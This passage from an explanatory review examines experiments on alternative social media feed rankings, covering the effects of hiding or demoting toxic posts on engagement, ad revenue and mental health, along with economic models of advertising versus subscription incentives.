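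Stray and colleagues suggest that the rankings might have felt worse because nobody tested them with users first, or because news about the other party is depressing. They also point out that the two rankings with significant losses, Challenging Stereotypes and Add News, added posts from accounts people didn't follow, which may have displaced posts those people valued. But Diverse Approval also added such posts, with hardly any loss, and Add News didn't delete anything.

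Challenging Stereotypes always replaced the most political fifth of a feed, even if the feed contained hardly any politics. Someone who mostly reads about woodworking could have had woodworking posts replaced with posts about party politics. Diverse Approval replaced only posts that it classified as political or social, and it rarely needed to add more of those because most feeds already had enough. This could explain the difference, though the published results don't test it.

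Removing hostility may also harm users. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller experiment in which three of the same researchers used shared software. For six weeks, their extension hid posts and comments with a toxicity score above 0.33 from some of 664 desktop users. Symptoms of anxiety and depression increased by 0.15 SD, and loneliness by 0.34 SD. Hiding a similar number of harmless posts at random had no such effect, so a shorter feed alone didn't cause the increases.

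The harm was greater for people who saw more posts from peers and fewer from big accounts. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think that hiding a friend's angry post also hides what people around the user are talking about. The experiment was small and the result is surprising, so it needs repeating. In the larger trial, ranking toxic posts lower and bridging posts higher had almost no effect on well-being (+0.003 SD, margin of error about 0.05). The results may differ because the two studies used different questionnaires, or because demoting a post is milder than hiding it.

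### How much of people's social media did it change?

The whole experiment lasted six months, but nobody had used a new ranking for that long when they answered the last survey in mid-January. By then, the Jigsaw rankings had been running for about four months. The other three had been running for about three months on X and Reddit, and slightly less on Facebook.

The first follow-up survey was in the week before the election, when the three contest entries had been changing Facebook feeds for only one or two weeks. The polarization estimate averages the two surveys, and about 60% of the responses came from the earlier one (5,700, compared with 3,739 in the last). Stray and colleagues argue that people adjust to a new ranking within about three months, so the trial probably captured the lasting effects. This argument is more convincing for time spent, which the extension recorded every day,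 than for attitudes.

Many people dropped out, but this doesn't seem to have biased the comparison, because they left the ranking groups and the control group at similar rates. Requiring people to keep the extension for a week also shouldn't have favoured any ranking, because most still had their normal feed at that point.

The extension couldn't change feeds on phones. About half of the participants said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media, but the extension recorded only about ten minutes a day across the three sites. A ranking that also changed the rest of their feeds might have larger effects, including on user experience. Some of the minutes missing from Facebook could also have moved to people's phones, where the extension didn't record them.

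Jigsaw partly funded the two rankings that used its classifiers. Its staff helped build both rankings and are among the paper's authors. One of those rankings produced the most attractive results. Stray and colleagues declare no competing interests, and they registered the outcomes they would measure before the rankings started, which makes it harder to choose flattering ones afterwards.

The published results also don't include how much toxic or political content people saw, which the team has left for another paper. Without that data, readers can't tell whether a ranking had little effect because it barely changed what people saw or because the change had little effect on them.

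The trial also could not change people's incentives for what to write. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that people learn from ranking which messages spread, and that this gradually changes what everyone can read. The trial's team expects larger benefits if a platform adopted these rankings, because journalists and politicians would have a reason to be more constructive. But they might also learn to add a touching personal story to the same attacks they make now, which Uprank Bridging would reward.

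The team has since built MySky, the Bluesky feed with a slider for constructiveness, which DiResta and Kramer present as the culmination of this work. People use MySky because they want such a feed, whereas the trial randomly assigned rankings to people who hadn't asked for them. Even if MySky's users were satisfied, that wouldn't show that most people would accept the same ranking as a default.

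## Do these alternatives cost platforms users and revenue?

Chronological feeds cut time on Facebook by 20%, while Meta's survey-based ranking raised the number of sessions very slightly, and the six-month trial of five rankings found no clear change in total time. But a platform that lives on advertising doesn't sell minutes. Roughly speaking:

ad revenue = users × posts each user sees × ads per post × price per ad

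A new ranking mainly affects the first two. Few of the tests described so far counted the ads people saw, so they give only an indirect idea of what a change would cost.

### Six weeks without toxic posts

An experiment on toxic posts did count ads. For *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues recruited 742 people in July 2022, mostly through Twitter ads aimed at Americans on desktop computers. The *American Economic Review* has accepted the paper and lists it as forthcoming.

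Participants installed a browser extension. For the first two weeks, it only recorded their activity. For the next six weeks, it also hid any post, comment or reply on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube whose text scored above 0.3 for toxicity, but only for 391 of the participants. Hiding an item usually took less than half a second, and the posts below moved up to fill the gap. The recruitment ads and instructions never mentioned toxicity.

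The extension hid 6.6% of the content the three platforms offered, and the average toxicity of what people saw fell by 73%. The table shows how use of each platform changed compared with the control group. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level.

| Measure, per user per day | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active time | −9.2%* | −1.5% | −6.8%* |
| Visits | −12% | −24%* | −22%* |
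| Posts and comments offered | −23%* | 0% | −5% |
| Ads offered | −27%* | −6% | – |
| Ad clicks | −19%* | −20%* | – |

The "offered" figures include items the extension hid, so their drop means people scrolled less. The estimate for time on Twitter is the least certain. Its confidence interval runs from a loss of about 10% to a gain of 7%, so Twitter may have lost as large a share of time as Facebook did.

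The number of ads people saw on Facebook fell by three times as large a percentage as the time they spent there, because Facebook puts ads between feed posts and people got through 25% fewer of those posts. Measuring only time spent would have greatly underestimated the loss.

The posts and comments that participants wrote also became less toxic, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues conclude that toxicity is contagious. Participants may instead have had fewer insults to answer, because toxic posts were hidden from them. In either case, if a platform hid toxic posts from everyone, its users would probably write fewer of them.

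It is less clear that people left because the toxicity was gone. The extension also removed posts the platform had predicted they would engage with, and hiding equally engaging harmless posts might have had a similar effect. The mix of topics hardly changed, which makes a change in topics a less likely explanation, but the experiment had no comparison group with posts hidden at random. The team's later study of mental health did have such a group, but it wasn't designed to measure engagement.

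The results also depend on a few hundred people whose habits vary greatly. Under a stricter method that accounts for each person behaving similarly from day to day, the fall in overall engagement is significant only at the 10% level, but the fall on Facebook is still significant at the 5% level.

### What the missing ads were worth

The paper gives average American ad prices for 2022, which make it possible to put the loss in money.

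| | Facebook | Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| Average ads per user per day | 8.59 | 9.81 |
| Change when toxic posts were hidden | −2.30 | −0.56 |
| Price per 1,000 ads | $6.72 | $1.74 |
| Lost revenue per user per day | 1.54 cents | 0.10 cents |

Together that is about 1.6 cents per user per day, or $6 a year. It sounds trivial, but at these prices all the desktop ads in the table brought in only about 7.5 cents a day, so the two companies lost roughly a fifth. (The paper estimates a total loss of $440 over the six weeks. At 1.6 cents a day, the 391 people in the treatment group would account for about $270 of that, so the larger figure seems to assume that nearly everyone had toxic posts hidden.)

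The estimate leaves out YouTube's video ads and all ads on phones. It also assumes ad prices stay the same. If Facebook showed every user 27% fewer ads, it would need to charge about 37% more per ad to keep its revenue the same, while Twitter would need to charge only 6% more.

Ad prices might rise, because ad space would be scarcer and some advertisers would pay extra to keep their ads away from insults. Nobody has measured how much extra they would pay. Twitter's average ad price fell from $1.75 in 2022 to $0.68 in 2023, after Elon Musk bought the company and many advertisers said they were worried about what their ads would appear next to, but it had risen to $2.23 by 2024. These changes are far larger than 6%, but too much else changed at Twitter to attribute them to toxicity.

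### Curiosity and enjoyment

The researchers tested whether lower use of a cleaner feed means that people like it less. In their survey experiment, 4,120 Americans copied out the text of two social media posts as practice for a paid job.

For the second post, some participants got a sentence expressing hatred of Black people, and others got the same sentence about Mondays. A third group got an obscene insult, and a fourth got a polite way of telling someone they were wrong. Participants could click to see the comments below the post, which took time and earned them nothing. They then named the lowest payment they would accept for copying out 100 posts, a measure of how unpleasant they expected the work to be.

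| Effect of the toxic version | Hateful post | Obscene post |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of opening the comments | +9.4 points | +2.8 points (not significant) |
| Payment demanded for 100 posts | +$0.62 | +$0.03 (not significant) |
| Entertainment rating (0–100) | −11 | +5 |

Overall, toxic posts raised the chance of opening the comments by 6.1 percentage points, from a typical rate of about a third. People were most curious about the hateful post, even though they found it less entertaining and, if anything, wanted more money to read others like it. The obscene post seems to have amused some people.

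The evidence of harm is weak. The 62-cent difference is no longer statistically significant once the researchers exclude people who were in the pilot study or who misunderstood the instructions. Changing "Mondays" to a racial group also changes what the post is about, so people may have clicked to see how anyone could defend it. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues revised the paper in May 2026, they kept the finding about curiosity in the abstract but dropped the statement that engagement and welfare don't necessarily rise and fall together.

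In Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues' mental health study, hiding toxic posts increased symptoms of anxiety and depression, which makes it even harder to say that people are better off with less engagement. The effect was 0.17 SD for people who mainly used Facebook and 0.21 SD for those who mainly used X, but only 0.01 SD for those who mainly used Reddit, where people gather around topics more than around friends. The researchers valued the lost quality of life at each person's income and put the cost at about $158 per person over six weeks. In the earlier experiment, the platforms lost about 69 cents in ad revenue per person over the same period. The $158 estimate comes from a single small experiment, but if it is even roughly right, users lost far more than the platforms did.

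### Losses that later turned into gains

Six weeks may be too short to judge a ranking change. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time fell by 0.5% at first, but the change proved beneficial within three months. Cunningham and colleagues describe a Facebook experiment that removed some of the quality signals from the ranking for a random group of users. The most important of these were the signals against clickbait and "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to show ads. After a month, the group was more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years it was less active than everyone else.

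These results are old, and nobody outside the companies can check them properly. YouTube's results come from an executive quoted in a business book. Facebook's one-month figure comes from a leaked 2019 document, and its two-year result comes from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz, which gives no figure for the size of the drop. Still, workshop participants generally believed that many quality signals improve long-run retention.

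A more recent advertising experiment showed a similar delay. When researchers replaced Facebook users' ads with ads meant for other people, the users' time on Facebook didn't clearly change in the first six weeks. Over 19 weeks, it was 13% lower. People apparently needed time to notice that Facebook had become less useful to them, or to change their habits after noticing.

There are some reasons to think Facebook would have regained part of the time it lost when toxic posts were hidden if it had made the change itself. Facebook and the other platforms didn't know what the extension was doing, and they kept offering the treatment group posts that were just as toxic as the control group's. A company could retrain its models and replace a hidden post with the best of all its candidates, whereas the extension could only move up the next post on the page. A company could also demote toxic posts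 instead of hiding them. In the six-month trial, the two rankings that used Jigsaw's classifiers demoted toxic posts, which reduced time spent on Facebook but increased it on X.

But the loss in the toxicity experiment was much larger to begin with. A platform can easily recover from a drop of 0.5%, but a drop of 9% is harder to recover from. The week-by-week results also show no sign of recovery within the six weeks.

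The content was also different. Clickbait disappoints people after they click, so they may gradually learn to trust the feed less, whereas people who click on an angry argument may get exactly what they expected. None of these experiments can rule out that removing clickbait helps platforms in the long run and removing insults doesn't.

### Why advertising can reward harmful posts

*A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski, 2024) suggests that an advertising platform might have an incentive to show harmful content if it makes people want to spend more time there, even as it makes their experience worse. For example, someone may hate seeing an insult and still be unable to resist reading the replies.

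An invented example shows how this works. Suppose a platform earns 20 cents in advertising for each hour of use.

| | Feed without insults | Feed with insults |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per month | 20 | 25 |
| Ad revenue per month | $4 | $5 |
| Value to the user per month | $10 | $7 |

Suppose a user values a feed at $10 without insults and $7 with them, and a platform funded by ads earns $1 more by showing the insults. The user stays on that platform anyway, because a feed worth $7 is better than none. A platform funded by subscriptions would remove the insults, because it could then charge this user up to $10 instead of $7.

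This model resembles Kleinberg and colleagues' model of moreish posts, except that here the platform acts knowingly. In both, a user who gets no value will leave.

The argument for subscriptions holds only if a platform has no network effects, which make a service worth more to each person as more people use it. Network effects are hard to avoid on a social network. For example, if insults keep someone's friends active on the platform, that person might pay more to be there too, and the owner would again have a reason to keep the insults.

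The survey experiment fits the model at least loosely for hateful posts, but not for obscene ones, which drew people in without making the task seem any worse. So even an advertising platform's interests may conflict with those of its users over only some of the posts a toxicity classifier would flag.

### How much do people mind ads?

Subscriptions may reward better content, but people have to be willing to pay for them. *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2026) treats ads as a price that people pay in attention. A browser extension recorded the activity of 1,810 American Facebook users for six weeks and then changed the ads for some of them. This is the same experiment in which some people got ads meant for others.

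Normally, about one item in eight in the Facebook feed was an ad. For one group, the extension hid most of these, so that the share of ads fell by 82%. Time on Facebook rose by only about 6%, and in the main analysis even that increase wasn't statistically significant. Dividing one by the other gives:

elasticity = 6% ÷ −82% ≈ −0.07

Showing 10% more ads would reduce time spent by about 0.7%, an elasticity of about −0.07. Another analysis of the data gives an elasticity of −0.16, which is still low. A nine-year experiment by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which also covered phones and removed ads for a random 0.5% of all Facebook users, found an elasticity of about 0.09 in magnitude.

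This suggests that Facebook could make up for people seeing 27% fewer ads with a cleaner feed by raising the share of ads from about 13% to 18%. At these elasticities, it would lose another 3% to 6% of people's time. That is a rough guess, because the experiment removed ads, and people may react more strongly when a platform adds them. Advertisers might also pay less for each ad. And if more ads would bring in more money, Facebook could add them without cleaning up the feed.

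The researchers then simulated a Facebook without ads that charges everyone the same subscription. It earned no more than the current version and left users worse off overall, mainly because people are much more sensitive to a price than to ads. When simulated users could choose between ads and a paid version, about 17% paid, and total profit hardly changed.

These results depend on a bold assumption about what people would pay. Participants had said how much money they would want for giving up Facebook for four weeks, and the researchers multiplied those amounts by 0.05, so someone who wanted $100 was assumed to pay $5. This ratio comes from earlier research, but subscriptions would look better if the true ratio were higher.

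The simulation also keeps the posts the same under both business models, so it leaves out the main advantage of subscriptions in the 2024 model, which is that the platform would have less reason to show harmful posts. A subscription could still be a good deal for users if it led to a much better feed, but no experiment here has tested that.

### Bonuses, targets and rivals

A company can reject a change that would benefit it, because staff bonuses often depend on engagement. In an example from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a team might discard a feature that reduces annoying notifications because daily use dips at first.

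Short tests also make the changes that teams do launch look better than they are. Suppose a team tries 20 changes that do nothing. By luck alone, the best of them will look better than the old version by almost two standard errors, and the team may report it as a success. A company can correct for this by choosing the winner with half of the data and measuring its effect with the other half. It can also run a long holdout, in which some users stay on the old version, but small services rarely have enough users for one.

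Platforms care about quality as well as engagement, according to Cunningham and colleagues, because of pressure from advertisers, regulators, app stores and the press, and because of their own ethics. Executives also know that engagement can be a poor guide to what people like. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they didn't like them.

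The toxicity experiment suggests that if a platform hides toxic content and its competitors don't, much of the user time it loses may go to them. People spent roughly two minutes a day less on the three platforms where the extension hid toxic content, but 1.8 minutes more on 38 other sites where it hid nothing, an increase of 22%. Most of the added time went to other social media, such as Reddit. The 1.8-minute estimate is imprecise, since anything from 0.2 to 3.4 minutes would fit the data.

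Rafael Jiménez-Durán, one of the researchers, argues in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, that platforms may therefore moderate too little. If a law made every platform demote toxic posts, people would have fewer places to go for them, and each company would presumably lose less. The experiment can't show how much less, because the other sites stayed the same. Jiménez-Durán makes a milder suggestion, that regulators could monitor which measures the ranking systems maximise and check whether these match users' long-term welfare.

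### Can smaller services afford to rank differently?

The Knight-Georgetown Institute finds the most promising feed designs at companies that don't depend on ordinary advertising. It gives no revenue or profit figures for any of them, so it is hard to say whether these designs are profitable.

Its best-known examples, LinkedIn and the dating app Hinge, sell both ads and subscriptions. According to the institute, their income depends on helping people find a job or a partner, so the companies succeed when their users do. That is only partly true of Hinge, which advertises itself as "designed to be deleted", because someone who finds a lasting relationship stops paying. Hinge does ask people whether they met their match and how the date went, and their answers are better evidence of value than another swipe. A general social feed has no equally obvious result to ask about.

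WeAre8, a video and text app, shares part of its ad revenue with users and charities, but that revenue still depends on people watching ads. On Bluesky, the company Graze runs a marketplace where people who make custom feeds can sell sponsored posts. If a feed carries too many, its followers can drop it without leaving Bluesky or losing their contacts. Feed makers therefore face more pressure to limit ads than Facebook does, because leaving Facebook means leaving friends behind.

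Other services cost little to run or don't need to make a profit. Sparkable is a non-profit, MySky is a research project, and the For You feed on Bluesky costs its operator about $30 a month. But Bluesky already stores the posts and accounts that its custom feeds use, so these costs are a poor guide to the cost of running a whole platform.

A large company can measure something better than clicks without changing its business model. Pinterest surveys people about whether its recommendations are inspiring and relevant, and uses the answers to judge new ranking models before it launches them.
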